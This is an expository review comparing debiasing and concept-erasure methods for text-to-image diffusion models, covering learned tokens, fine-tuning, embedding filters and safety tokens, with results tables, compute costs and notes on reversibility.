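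Shen and colleagues' tokens did better than earlier work would suggest. V\* and the fixed token that Hou and colleagues tried both struggled with biases in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues' tokens are also fixed, but they produced an average split of about 62–38 across new occupations ranging from sergeant to legal secretary. This is probably because training covered 1,000 occupations and penalised an imbalance in either direction. The tokens also come first in the prompt, so the text encoder can combine them differently with "sergeant" than with "legal secretary".

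The similarity scores seem to favour the denoising network, and some of that advantage could be real. Reducing the gap from 0.67 to 0.22 means changing the person's sex in at least 22% of the images, and the average similarity could still be 0.90 if the other images hardly changed. But this version also produced damaged skin and faces that fooled the classifier. For those faces, high similarity to the original is a sign of failure, because the person should have changed and didn't.

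Shen and colleagues counted men and women with a different classifier from the one used in the loss, but classifiers trained on similar photographs can share a weakness. They don't report how many faces had this problem, so the true gap for the denoising network may be larger than 0.22.

This experiment separates where a method stores its change from how it learns that change. All the trained versions learned from finished images, with gradients passing back through the denoising steps. ITI-GEN's tokens learn from CLIP alone, and a projection matrix comes from text embeddings. If ITI-GEN does worse than a fine-tuned encoder, its training signal may be the reason rather than the small size of its tokens.

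Learning tokens this way probably takes nearly as long as fine-tuning the text encoder, because the gradient has to pass through the denoising network in both cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tokens take little compute to learn. Hou and colleagues criticize V\*, which also learned through the generator, for needing a lot of computation and memory.

### New occupations and ordinary captions

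Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning of the text encoder with four other methods. Their measure for race is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. With four racial groups, it can't exceed 0.50, because even if everyone belongs to one group, both groups in half of the pairs have a share of zero. For the eight combinations of gender and race, the maximum is 0.25. The unmodified model's score of 0.42 for race is therefore much worse than it looks beside its 0.67 for gender.

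| Method | Target | Gender gap | Race gap | Sex and race combined | CLIP similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| debiasVL | Gender | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Gender | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Request for variety | Gender | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Concept Algebra | Gender | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
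| Fine-tuning | Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning | Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuning | Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning for gender or race alone did not reduce bias in the other, and fine-tuning for race slightly increased the gender gap. Fine-tuning for both at once gave the best balance on every measure, but also produced the images that differed most from the originals.

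Unified Concept Editing edits named occupations, and it was at a disadvantage in this test because Shen and colleagues gave it the 37 occupations from its original paper but tested it on their own list of 50. Its score of 0.59 mostly shows that its edits don't spread to other occupations.

The result for debiasVL depends heavily on the set-up. Shen and colleagues reran it with two generators, two prompt templates and two sets of training occupations:

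| Generator and template | Unmodified | debiasVL, its original occupations | debiasVL, Shen and colleagues' occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1, "A photo of a…" | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| SD 2.1, "a photo of the face of a…" | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SD 1.5, "A photo of a…" | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| SD 1.5, "a photo of the face of a…" | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Adding a few words to the prompt increased debiasVL's gap from 0.38 to 0.98, with the same generator and training occupations. Its projection appears to make bias worse in the main comparison, but it reduced bias in three of the four cases on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator it was developed on. This variation is a reason to distrust any single number, good or bad, for debiasVL.

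Real prompts rarely follow a template, so Shen and colleagues also tested 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting". The unmodified generator had a gender gap of 0.60 (printed as 1.60 in the paper, which is impossible on this scale). Fine-tuning for gender and race reduced the gap to 0.32. Unified Concept Editing and the request for variety each reduced it to 0.51, and debiasVL raised it to 0.84.

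The race gap fell much less on these captions, from 0.39 to 0.30, than on the template, where it fell from 0.42 to 0.09. The reductions also varied widely between captions. The gender gap fell from 0.84 to 0.03 for a chef leaning on a table, but only from 0.76 to 0.59 for a portrait of a flamenco dancer.

Adding other kinds of prompts to the training set helped, but unevenly. A single model trained on four kinds of prompts reduced the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.23 for occupations, from 0.56 to 0.37 for sports, from 0.41 to 0.31 for occupations with a style or setting, and from 0.37 to 0.18 for personal descriptions.

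Fine-tuning also has unintended effects on other attributes. When Shen and colleagues balanced gender and race, the share of older people fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. One author's impression from a small set of images, generated from 19 prompts written by real users, was that most stayed close to the originals, but some cartoons became noisier and the generator seemed to lose some of its ability to draw Snoop Dogg.

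### ITI-GEN beside fine-tuning

None of the experiments described so far includes ITI-GEN. In the ITI-GEN paper, Zhang and colleagues compare it with one fine-tuning method, Custom Diffusion, which trains part of the generator on reference pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Custom Diffusion lowered the KL divergence for sex only slightly, from 0.343 to 0.309, while ITI-GEN brought it almost to zero. For smiling, Custom Diffusion made the imbalance much worse, raising the divergence from 0.134 to 0.469. But people use Custom Diffusion to teach a generator a particular subject, and it isn't trained to produce balanced images, so these results are little evidence that ITI-GEN would also beat methods like Shen and colleagues'.

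*LightFair* has the most direct comparison. Han and colleagues compared their method with 14 other debiasing methods, including ITI-GEN, AITTI and Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 images for each of six occupations. They used three racial groups, so the race gap cannot exceed 0.67. CLIP scores here are out of 100, and a lower FID is better.

| Method | What it changes | Gender gap | Race gap | Prompt match | Similarity to original | FID |
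|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 0.73 | 0.54 | 29.3 | – | 275 |
| ITI-GEN | Learned tokens | 0.39 | 0.31 | 28.4 | 68.8 | 247 |
| AITTI | Learned tokens | 0.41 | 0.25 | 29.0 | 77.3 | 267 |
| Textual inversion | Learned tokens | 0.56 | 0.47 | 28.8 | 75.4 | 279 |
| Fair Mapping | Layer after the encoder | 0.46 | 0.34 | 29.3 | 76.0 | 279 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Cross-attention weights | 0.78 | 0.44 | 28.9 | 82.7 | 274 |
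| Shen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.20 | 29.3 | 76.2 | 278 |
| LightFair | Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.18 | 30.6 | 80.1 | 234 |

(Similarity and FID are from the gender test.)

ITI-GEN matches Shen and colleagues' method on gender, and LightFair's lead over them is no larger than the variation between repeated runs (about 0.06 to 0.08 for each of the three). On a second measure, fairness discrepancy, ITI-GEN scored 0.18 for gender, close to LightFair's 0.17 and better than the 0.22 for Shen and colleagues' method. Fine-tuning has a clearer lead on race, and it kept the images closer to the originals than ITI-GEN did. AITTI's images stayed about as close to the originals as those from fine-tuning, so learned tokens don't always lead to low similarity.

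Han and colleagues also measured whether images of men and women match the prompt equally well. The difference was 1.90 points for the unmodified generator, 1.27 for ITI-GEN, 0.99 for LightFair and 2.31 for Shen and colleagues' method. These figures vary a lot between runs, but they illustrate that generating as many images of women as of men doesn't guarantee that both sets will be equally good.

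In a separate study, 30 people rated LightFair's images highest for fairness, at 4.3 out of 5, but agreed only slightly with each other. They also rated Fair Mapping above Shen and colleagues' method (3.8 against 3.2), although Shen and colleagues' method did better on the measured gaps. The study included no learned tokens.

### Why the rankings conflict

The ITI-GEN result in LightFair is hard to reconcile with earlier ones. A gap of 0.39 is about a 70–30 split between the sexes. If the program used each sex's tokens equally often and one sex's tokens always worked, the other's must have failed 39% of the time. Hou and colleagues measured a split of roughly 56–44 for ITI-GEN over 24 occupations. Both results are on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the base model can't explain the difference.

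The classifier might be part of the explanation, since Hou and colleagues counted with CLIP, which is also used to train ITI-GEN's tokens. The implementation may matter more. Han and colleagues list ITI-GEN among the methods that fine-tune the text encoder, which it doesn't do. That could just be loose wording, but it makes comparisons with the original results risky.

Han and colleagues also seem to have tested a different version of Shen and colleagues' method from the recommended one. They count 18.26 million trained parameters for it, but rank-50 LoRA in every attention and feed-forward layer of the text encoder would need only about 8.3 million. In another test, they use a "debiased" denoising network from this method, although the recommended version doesn't train that network. They therefore probably trained both the text encoder and the denoising network. That version had the smallest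 gap in Shen and colleagues' ablation, 0.17, so its gap of 0.38 here must come from something else, such as the different prompt template, occupations or classifier.

LightFair's training procedure takes an occupation and generates pictures of it, so LightFair appears to have learned from the six occupations in the test, which may have given it an advantage. Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on others. On 30 ordinary captions that mention the same six occupations, LightFair reduced the gender gap only from 0.61 to 0.48. Shen and colleagues report a larger reduction for captions, from 0.60 to 0.32, though they used different captions.

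The conflicting results for debiasVL are easier to explain. Han and colleagues found that debiasVL cut the gender gap from 0.85 to 0.43 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Shen and colleagues also found a reduction on that generator. In LightFair, however, Unified Concept Editing increased the gap on both generators, and neither the base model nor the template obviously explains the increase.

In a newer paper, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare Text Embedding Steering with the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report gender gaps of 0.39 for ITI-GEN, 0.38 for Shen and colleagues' method and 0.30 for LightFair. These figures match those in the LightFair paper to the last digit, including the variation between runs, so Kim and colleagues almost certainly copied them, and they don't independently confirm the LightFair ranking.

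Copying results also weakens the comparison with Kim and colleagues' own method, which had a gap of only 0.09. They measured it with FairFace, while LightFair used different classifiers. Their method also assigns half of each batch to each sex after looking at previews, whereas the split from a fine-tuned generator is left to chance, so even a perfectly fair one would have an average gap of 0.08 with 100 images.

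Text Embedding Steering's better balance came with somewhat lower fidelity. Its images matched the prompt less well than LightFair's (28.7 against 30.6) and were less similar to the originals (73.9 against 80.1). Small differences in FID mean little in these tables, because Kim and colleagues give the unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 an FID of 259 in their main table and 247 in an ablation. That difference is larger than the five points between their method and LightFair on the same generator.

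*FairQueue* compares its delayed tokens with ITI-GEN but not with fine-tuning, and the LightFair table doesn't include it. This is unfortunate because FairQueue repairs ITI-GEN's clearest weakness in that table, its low similarity to the original images. Fu and colleagues ran both FairQueue and ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 3, but didn't include a fine-tuned model in the comparison.

### What each method costs

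The figures below come from different graphics cards and generators, so only large differences matter.

| Method | Training | What to store | Time to generate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | None | A list of words | No extra work | – |
| ITI-GEN | About 5 minutes on one A4500 per attribute | Under 10 KB per category | Not reported | Zhang and colleagues |
| Five tokens trained through the generator | Not reported separately | About 15 KB | Not reported | Shen and colleagues |
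| Embedding Arithmetic | None | 14 vectors | 7.9 s per image, against 7.8 s | Sambandham and Schön |
| Text Embedding Steering | None | Nothing | 37.3 s per image, against 3.2 s | Kim and colleagues |
| FairRAG | Not reported | A matrix and a photograph collection | About 3.0 s per image, against 2.8 s | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Unified Concept Editing | Under a minute, plus test images | New cross-attention matrices | 0.066 s per step | Gandikota and colleagues; *LightFair* |
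| Fair Mapping | 3.6 s per round; total not reported | 0.79 million numbers | 0.066 s per step | *LightFair* |
| LightFair | 2.4 s per round; total not reported | 3.7 million numbers | 0.063 s per step | *LightFair* |
| Shen and colleagues | 48 hours on eight A100s | LoRA matrices | 0.070 s per step | Shen and colleagues; *LightFair* |

ITI-GEN's biggest advantage is in training time. Shen and colleagues' method takes 384 GPU hours, more than 4,000 times as many as ITI-GEN needs for one attribute, even though Shen and colleagues used faster GPUs.

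LightFair's training is much lighter than Shen and colleagues', but the 2.4 seconds per round probably leaves out some of the work. Each round generates new pictures of each group, with a recommended batch of 50, and a single 20-step picture takes 1.3 seconds at 0.063 seconds per denoising step. The total training time also depends on how many occupations need training.

The times per step are nearly the same for all the methods that change weights. Unified Concept Editing only replaces matrices with others of the same size, so its 0.066 seconds is probably the generator's normal time per step on that card. The difference from LightFair's 0.063 seconds would then be ordinary variation. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, LightFair reports 0.087 seconds for debiasVL and 0.057 for its own method. I would not read much into that difference either, because debiasVL needs only one matrix multiplication before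 generation starts.

Whether it is better to spend computing time on training or on generation depends on the number of images. Text Embedding Steering adds 34 seconds to each image, so after about 40,000 images it has used as much GPU time as Shen and colleagues' whole training run. Fine-tuning is therefore not worthwhile for a few hundred balanced portraits, but it could easily save time for a service that makes millions of images. Embedding Arithmetic adds almost no computing time at either stage, which makes the lack of a direct comparison with fine-tuning more frustrating.

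Storage hardly matters for most of these methods, since even LightFair's LoRA matrices take only about 7 MB. Unified Concept Editing changes only the cross-attention matrices of the denoising network, although Han and colleagues list 860 million trained parameters for it, which is the size of the whole network.

### Access and reversibility

Hard prompts work with any generator, including commercial ones that run only on their owner's servers. ITI-GEN inserts vectors among the token embeddings, and Embedding Arithmetic changes the encoder's output, so neither can be used through an image service that accepts only text. The service's owner could use both methods, but could also fine-tune the generator.

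Kim and colleagues recommend training-free methods for closed or already deployed generators. That advice suits the company that runs the generator, but not an outside user. Text Embedding Steering has to read the half-finished image and compute gradients through the denoising network, so it requires more access to the generator than using ITI-GEN's finished tokens does.

Learned tokens, demographic directions and separate LoRA files are all easy to remove, but undoing Unified Concept Editing requires a copy of the original matrices. Tokens are more practical than LoRA because a program can switch them on or off for each prompt without changing the model. With LoRA, a service that handles many prompts at once would have to manage two versions of the encoder.

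### Reuse with other prompts and generators

Zhang and colleagues also used ITI-GEN's tokens with InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to instructions. But neither the tokens nor a fine-tuned encoder will work with a generator that uses a different text encoder. Han and colleagues trained LightFair separately for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which use different encoders.

Fine-tuning has better evidence on varied prompts, because Shen and colleagues and Han and colleagues both tested it on captions. ITI-GEN was tested mostly on short prompts with a different occupation. Learned tokens might do as well on captions, though the five-token prefix would be a better candidate than ITI-GEN because it was trained on 1,000 occupations.

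Results for pictures of several people also favour fine-tuning over applying a single demographic direction to the whole image. Shen and colleagues' model reduced the gender gap over all faces from 0.43 to 0.18 with two people in the picture, and from 0.42 to 0.16 with three. Counting only the largest face gave a gap of 0.26 in both cases. The two ways of counting should give about the same gap if everyone in a picture had the same sex, so at least some pictures probably mixed men and women. With two people, LightFair reduced the gap from 0.35 to 0.13 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.65 to 0.54 on 2.1.

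### Several attributes and other proportions

Fine-tuning has the stronger results when several attributes are balanced at once. Shen and colleagues balanced sex and race in the same training run, which took no longer than balancing only one of them. ITI-GEN can combine tokens that it learned separately, but when Gallo Fernández and colleagues did this for sex, age and eyeglasses, some combinations were badly underrepresented. It did much better with sex and age alone. The two studies balanced different attributes, so the comparison isn't exact.

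LightFair's combined LoRA files for gender and race halved the average gap between the six groups on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they reduced it only from 0.32 to 0.23, where the largest possible average gap is 0.33.

The methods can also be combined. Han and colleagues paired LightFair's text encoder with the denoising network from their run of Shen and colleagues' method, which reduced the gender gap to 0.23, from 0.30 with LightFair alone. Pairing the encoder with the network from Unified Concept Editing gave 0.31, no improvement over LightFair alone. In principle, a program could also add learned tokens to prompts for a fine-tuned generator, though tokens trained with the old encoder might need retraining.

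For targets other than equal shares, learned tokens are more convenient, because a new proportion needs no retraining.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a generator so that 25% of the people it depicted would be old, while also balancing gender and race. The fine-tuning took 56 hours on eight A100s. They set the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the generator could have met it by making the white women young and the Black men old. Across all occupations, 24.8% of the people were old. The share still varied by about nine percentage points between occupations, down from 26 in the unmodified generator, which depicted every senator as old.

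## Erasing objects, styles and unsafe content with embeddings or with fine-tuning

Debiasing usually aims for equal shares of each group in the generated images, whereas concept erasure aims to remove a concept from them entirely. The hard part of erasure is doing this without changing the generator's images for other prompts, since a generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would also remove the concept.

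Embedding methods are better suited to removing a concept entirely than to producing equal shares of different groups. Projection left men and women unbalanced because the generator's default output was unbalanced. But for most prompts, the default image contains no dogs or nudity, so removing these concepts from the prompt embedding is often enough. The exceptions are things the generator adds even when the prompt does not mention them, such as trees beside a road.

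### Scores for removal and damage

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, combine both requirements in one score for objects:

H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Here a is the percentage of images without the object when the prompt names it, b is the same percentage when the prompt paraphrases the name, and c is the percentage of images in which other requested objects still appear. If a method always removes the object but also loses half of the other objects, H is 3 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 75. H approaches zero as c approaches zero.

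Removal rates also need a baseline from the unmodified model. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) gave an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 long descriptions of celebrities that left out their names. A face recogniser failed to find the celebrity in 92.5% of the images, so a method that did nothing would appear to have a 92.5% removal rate on these prompts.

### Training the generator to avoid a concept

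One way to remove nudity is to retrain the generator without explicit pictures. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, using 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares this version with an earlier one on I2P, a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The number of images with exposed body parts fell only from 796 to 417.

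Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes an existing generator and needs only the name of the concept. It starts with two copies of the denoising network and trains one of them, f, while the other, f\*, stays frozen. If c is the embedding of the concept's name, the training target is

f(x, t, c) → f\*(x, t, ∅) − η · [f\*(x, t, c) − f\*(x, t, ∅)]

The right-hand side is the classifier-free guidance formula with a negative scale, −η, so ESD in effect builds a negative prompt into the weights. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh" at one point in the image. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. After training, the name "Van Gogh" moves the image away from his style about as strongly as it used to move it towards that style.

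The formula comes from a goal stated in probabilities. If P\* is the original generator's distribution over images, the new one should satisfy

P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c | x)^η

With η = 1, if the original model gives one image a 0.9 probability of matching the concept and another a 0.1 probability, the likelihood of generating the first relative to the second falls by a factor of nine.

In each training step, the trained copy partly generates an image from the concept's name. The frozen copy then makes its two predictions, and the program adjusts the trained copy to match the target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with one image per step.

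ESD's effect depends on which layers are trained. Cross-attention layers connect the prompt to the image, so training only these layers (ESD-x) mostly affects prompts that name the concept. The remaining layers help to draw a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so training them (ESD-u) removes it more widely. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for an artist's style and ESD-u for nudity. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles lost some of their features too. Xiong and colleagues' tests support using ESD-u for nudity. A detector found 751 exposed body parts in the unmodified generator's images, 410 with ESD-x and 55 with ESD-u.

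ESD remains a common baseline. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) compare new methods with it on flow-matching generators. These generators predict a velocity (the direction in which the image should change) instead of the noise, but ESD's loss also works on velocities.

### Filtering the prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) filters the prompt embedding and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It encodes several phrases for the unwanted concept and treats the span of their vectors as the concept's space.

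To find the tokens responsible for the concept, the program leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the others, and measures how far this average lies from the concept's space. If leaving out a token moves the average away, that token probably brought the prompt closer to the concept. The program flags a token if the distance without it is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens.

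Suppose the concept lies along the first axis and a prompt has three token vectors, (4, 3), (0, 5) and (0, 5). Removing the first token leaves an average of (0, 5), at a distance of 5 from the axis. Removing either of the others leaves an average of (2, 4), at a distance of 4. Because the distance is 25% greater when the first token is removed, the program flags that token and projects it to (0, 3), leaving the other tokens unchanged. A further projection keeps the new vector within the space spanned by the prompt's averages, which limits damage to the image.

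The generator uses the filtered embedding for only some of the denoising steps, and the number depends on how much the projection changes the prompt:

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

Yoon and colleagues call this adaptive, but the formula as printed can only give five to nine steps. SAFREE also weakens some coarse features of the image during generation, so it isn't purely an embedding method.

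On I2P, SAFREE reduced the rate of unsafe images from 17.8% to 3.4%. ESD reduced it to 14.0%, and Unified Concept Editing, whose closed-form edit can also redirect the name of an unwanted concept to something harmless, reduced it to 10.3%. MACE, which changes the weights to erase many concepts at once, did slightly better than SAFREE at 2.3%, but its images matched ordinary captions less well (29.4, against 31.1 for SAFREE and 31.3 for the unmodified generator). On several harder sets of prompts, SAFREE cut unsafe images by roughly half on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and the images matched their prompts almost as well as before.

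### Subtracting a concept from the whole prompt

SAFREE changes only the tokens it flags. Xiong and colleagues object that the text encoder spreads a concept's meaning across the whole prompt, so traces remain in the other tokens. Their method, Semantic Surgery, therefore changes the entire embedding:

e′ = e − ρ · (E(concept) − E(empty prompt))

This is a demographic direction with the sign reversed, except that the strength ρ depends on the prompt. The program computes the cosine s between the prompt embedding and the concept's direction, and sets

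ρ = sigmoid((s − β) / 0.02)

The threshold β is −0.12 for objects. A prompt with s = −0.08 gets ρ = 0.88, so the program subtracts 88% of the direction. A prompt with s = −0.16 gets ρ = 0.12, and the program leaves it unchanged because it treats any ρ below 0.5 as zero.

Erasing several concepts by subtracting each one's direction in turn would repeatedly remove anything they share. For example, "gull" and "sparrow" share the concept "bird", so subtracting both could damage images of every other bird. Xiong and colleagues instead encode the names together, separated by commas, and subtract one joint direction.

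An optional second pass runs a detector on the finished picture to catch concepts that the generator adds by itself. If the detector finds the concept, the program subtracts it from the original prompt embedding and generates the picture again.

### A safety token on every prompt

Neither SAFREE nor Semantic Surgery requires training. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains four tokens, one each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and appends all four to every prompt. The tokens enter before the text encoder, like ITI-GEN's, but PromptGuard learns them from the generator's noise predictions, not from CLIP.

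The training data included 789 unsafe prompts and 200 harmless ones. For each unsafe image, Yuan and colleagues made a safer version with an image-editing method that kept the rest of the scene, for example by adding clothes. The loss for an unsafe prompt is, in words,

−λ · (error on the unsafe image) + (1 − λ) · (error on the safer image)

On unsafe prompts, minimising the loss makes the generator worse at reconstructing the unsafe image and better at reconstructing the safe one. On harmless prompts, the loss is the ordinary denoising error, which penalises changes the token makes to images that need no correction.

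PromptGuard reduced the average share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 39.21% to 5.84%. A second classifier gave similar figures, 38.46% and 6.18%. Unified Concept Editing did almost as well as PromptGuard on sexual content (1.83% unsafe against 1.50%), but much worse on political content (29.83% against 12.17%). Yuan and colleagues used automatic classifiers and avoided a large human study because it would have exposed people to harmful images.

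The tokens seem less specialised than their names suggest. When Yuan and colleagues trained a fifth token for self-harm, that token alone reduced unsafe images in the category from 44.5% to 23.5%. The four original tokens, which they hadn't trained on self-harm as a separate category, reduced them to 14.5%, and all five together to 10.33%. Each extra token also slightly weakens the match between images and harmless prompts, because the program appends it whether or not it is needed. The prompt match score fell from 26.52 to 25.96 with four tokens and to 25.68 with five.

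### Removal rates side by side

Xiong and colleagues provide the widest comparison between the two families, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 throughout. The object columns show averages over ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, based on counts from an independent detector. The last column counts exposed body parts in images from I2P. Receler, like ESD and MACE, works by training.

| Method | Object remains, named (%) | Object remains, paraphrased (%) | Other objects drawn (%) | H | Body parts |
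|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.1 | 87.2 | 87.3 | – | 751 |
| ESD-u | 12.5 | 39.4 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 55 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.3 | 28.2 | 85.5 | 81.9 | 165 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 13.8 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 123 |
| Receler | 2.5 | 10.0 | 81.6 | 88.7 | 159 |
| SAFREE | – | – | – | – | 82 |
| Semantic Surgery, one pass | 4.0 | 6.4 | 87.4 | 92.2 | 47 |
| Semantic Surgery, two passes | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 1 |

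The single-pass row is the fairer one to compare with fine-tuning, since a program could also check a fine-tuned generator's pictures and reject the failures. On a single pass, Semantic Surgery's lead over ESD-u on nudity is small, with 47 detections against 55. The drop to 1 with a second pass is less impressive than it looks, because NudeNet both triggers that pass and does the final count, so nudity it misses neither triggers a second pass nor gets counted. The count is also a loose measure of nudity, since more than half of the unmodified generator's 751 detections were armpits, bellies or feet.

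The object results are stronger evidence for editing the embedding. Even with one pass, Semantic Surgery removed objects described by paraphrase more reliably than any of the fine-tuned models did, and it kept the other objects intact.

Independent benchmarks have so far concentrated on methods that change weights. Wei and colleagues tested five such methods, but no embedding filters, on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, styles and logos. The table covers three of the methods. The first two columns give the percentage of images without the erased object, and the others give the percentage in which something else still appears correctly.

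| Method | Object gone, named | Object gone, described | Unrelated objects kept | Similar objects kept | Similar styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.7 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 68.7 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 82.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 58.1 |

Whether ESD or Unified Concept Editing erases more reliably depends on the test. ESD removed named objects more often here, but less often in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. ESD also did worse in *M-ErasureBench* (2025), where the erased concept still appeared in 26.5% of its images, compared with 18.5% for Unified Concept Editing and 96.1% before any erasure.

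### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing a concept does the most damage to similar concepts because their embeddings and visual features overlap with the target's. After erasing "bicycle", for example, the generators in Wei and colleagues' test had trouble drawing a motorbike. The damage was worse for styles than for objects, and ESD preserved fewer than a third of the similar styles that the unmodified generator could produce. *CRCE* (2025) attributes this kind of damage to ESD's loss, which refers only to the target and has no term that protects related concepts.

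Embedding filters can cause the same problem. When Yoon and colleagues used SAFREE to erase Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it in 35% of the images instead of 95%, but its accuracy on other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%. Unified Concept Editing preserved the other artists' styles but didn't remove Van Gogh's at all. When SAFREE erased the style of the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan in a second test, pictures in other artists' styles changed almost as much as those in hers (0.39 against 0.40 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference). GPT-4o still recognised most of the other artists, so their styles largely survived even though the pictures changed.

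Semantic Surgery did much better when Xiong and colleagues erased 100 artists at once and tried to keep 100 others. They measured CLIP similarity between each image and a prompt naming the artist, which is about 29 for both sets with the unmodified generator. Semantic Surgery lowered the score to 20.8 for the erased artists and kept it at 28.8 for the others. MACE scored 22.6 and 28.6. ESD-x scored 20.9 and 21.2, so it damaged the styles it should have kept almost as much as those it should have erased. However, Gandikota and colleagues designed ESD to erase a single concept, so erasing 100 is a severe test.

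In the style test, Semantic Surgery's FID and prompt match on 30,000 ordinary captions were identical to the unmodified generator's, as expected if the captions almost never reached the threshold for subtraction. A fine-tuned generator uses its changed weights for every prompt, and PromptGuard adds its tokens to every prompt, so both can alter images for ordinary captions.

Erasure can also affect the balance between groups. Wei and colleagues used CLIP similarity to compare images of "a person" with images of "a man" and "a woman". The unmodified generator's images of "a person" were closer to those of "a man" by 0.005. After erasure with ESD, the difference was between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the type of concept erased. Wei and colleagues write that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but their CLIP scores for Black and Asian people stayed the same or fell. These small differences measure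 similarity, so a developer would have to count the men and women in the images to find out how much the balance had changed.

### Time per image

Fine-tuning takes time before any images are generated. Yoon and colleagues needed about 4,500 seconds to erase nudity with ESD and about one second with Unified Concept Editing. Generating each image then took 6.78 seconds with either method, compared with 9.85 seconds with SAFREE.

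Semantic Surgery's subtraction adds much less time. On an RTX 4090, it raised the time per image from 3.11 to 3.21 seconds, compared with 3.96 for SAFREE. With the second pass, the worst case was 6.43 seconds, but the average on I2P was 4.09 because only some images needed regenerating. In Yuan and colleagues' test, generating an image took 1.39 seconds with PromptGuard and 1.38 without it.

Wei and colleagues report that weight-changing methods make generation several times slower. They measured between 5.1 and 19.8 seconds per image for Unified Concept Editing, depending on the type of concept, and about 2.5 for the unmodified generator. The slowdown probably comes from the software, because the edited network is no larger than the original. Yuan and colleagues also found Unified Concept Editing slow, and explain that its code doesn't use the optimised library that ran the faster methods.

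### Who can switch the erasure off

The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored unsafe pictures, but anyone running the open code could disable it. Gandikota and colleagues give this as a main reason for changing the weights instead. SAFREE, Semantic Surgery and PromptGuard have the same weakness as the filter, because they consist of separate code or a few extra vectors that someone who downloads the generator can leave out. ESD's changes are part of the weights, so every copy of the model includes them.

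Users' ability to leave out learned embeddings matters more for erasure than for debiasing. Without ITI-GEN's tokens, the generator produces its usual biased output, which few people have a strong reason to want. With erasure, the person running the generator may want the content the embedding is meant to block.

Erasing a concept from a model's weights helps only if people can't get the unedited version. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are already public, so an edited copy restricts only those who choose to use it. A developer can avoid this problem by erasing the concept before the first release. A weight change is harder to undo than a filter, but concepts that researchers reported as erased have often proved recoverable.

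On a hosted service, users can't remove either kind of safeguard. Yuan and colleagues point out that a company such as Midjourney could add PromptGuard to its own system. It then helps that an embedding is easy to switch off, because the owner can apply different rules to different users. For example, Yoon and colleagues note that some people with post-traumatic stress disorder may find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing. A service could filter those subjects for one person without removing them for everyone else. Doing the same with ESD would require a separate set of weights for each combination of erased concepts, and the version Yoon and colleagues tested changes about 95% of the network.

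## Deciding which prompts to balance, and towards what proportions

Unlike erasure, debiasing needs a target proportion, and one target can't suit every prompt. Suppose a program appends ITI-GEN's tokens for men to half of all prompts and its tokens for women to the other half. This works for "a photo of a doctor", but for "a photo of a female doctor", the tokens for men contradict the prompt. For a named man, or an office that only men have held, half the images show the wrong sex. In group scenes, applying a single demographic direction to "four nurses" makes all four the same sex.

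### Google's suspension of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles*, 2024).

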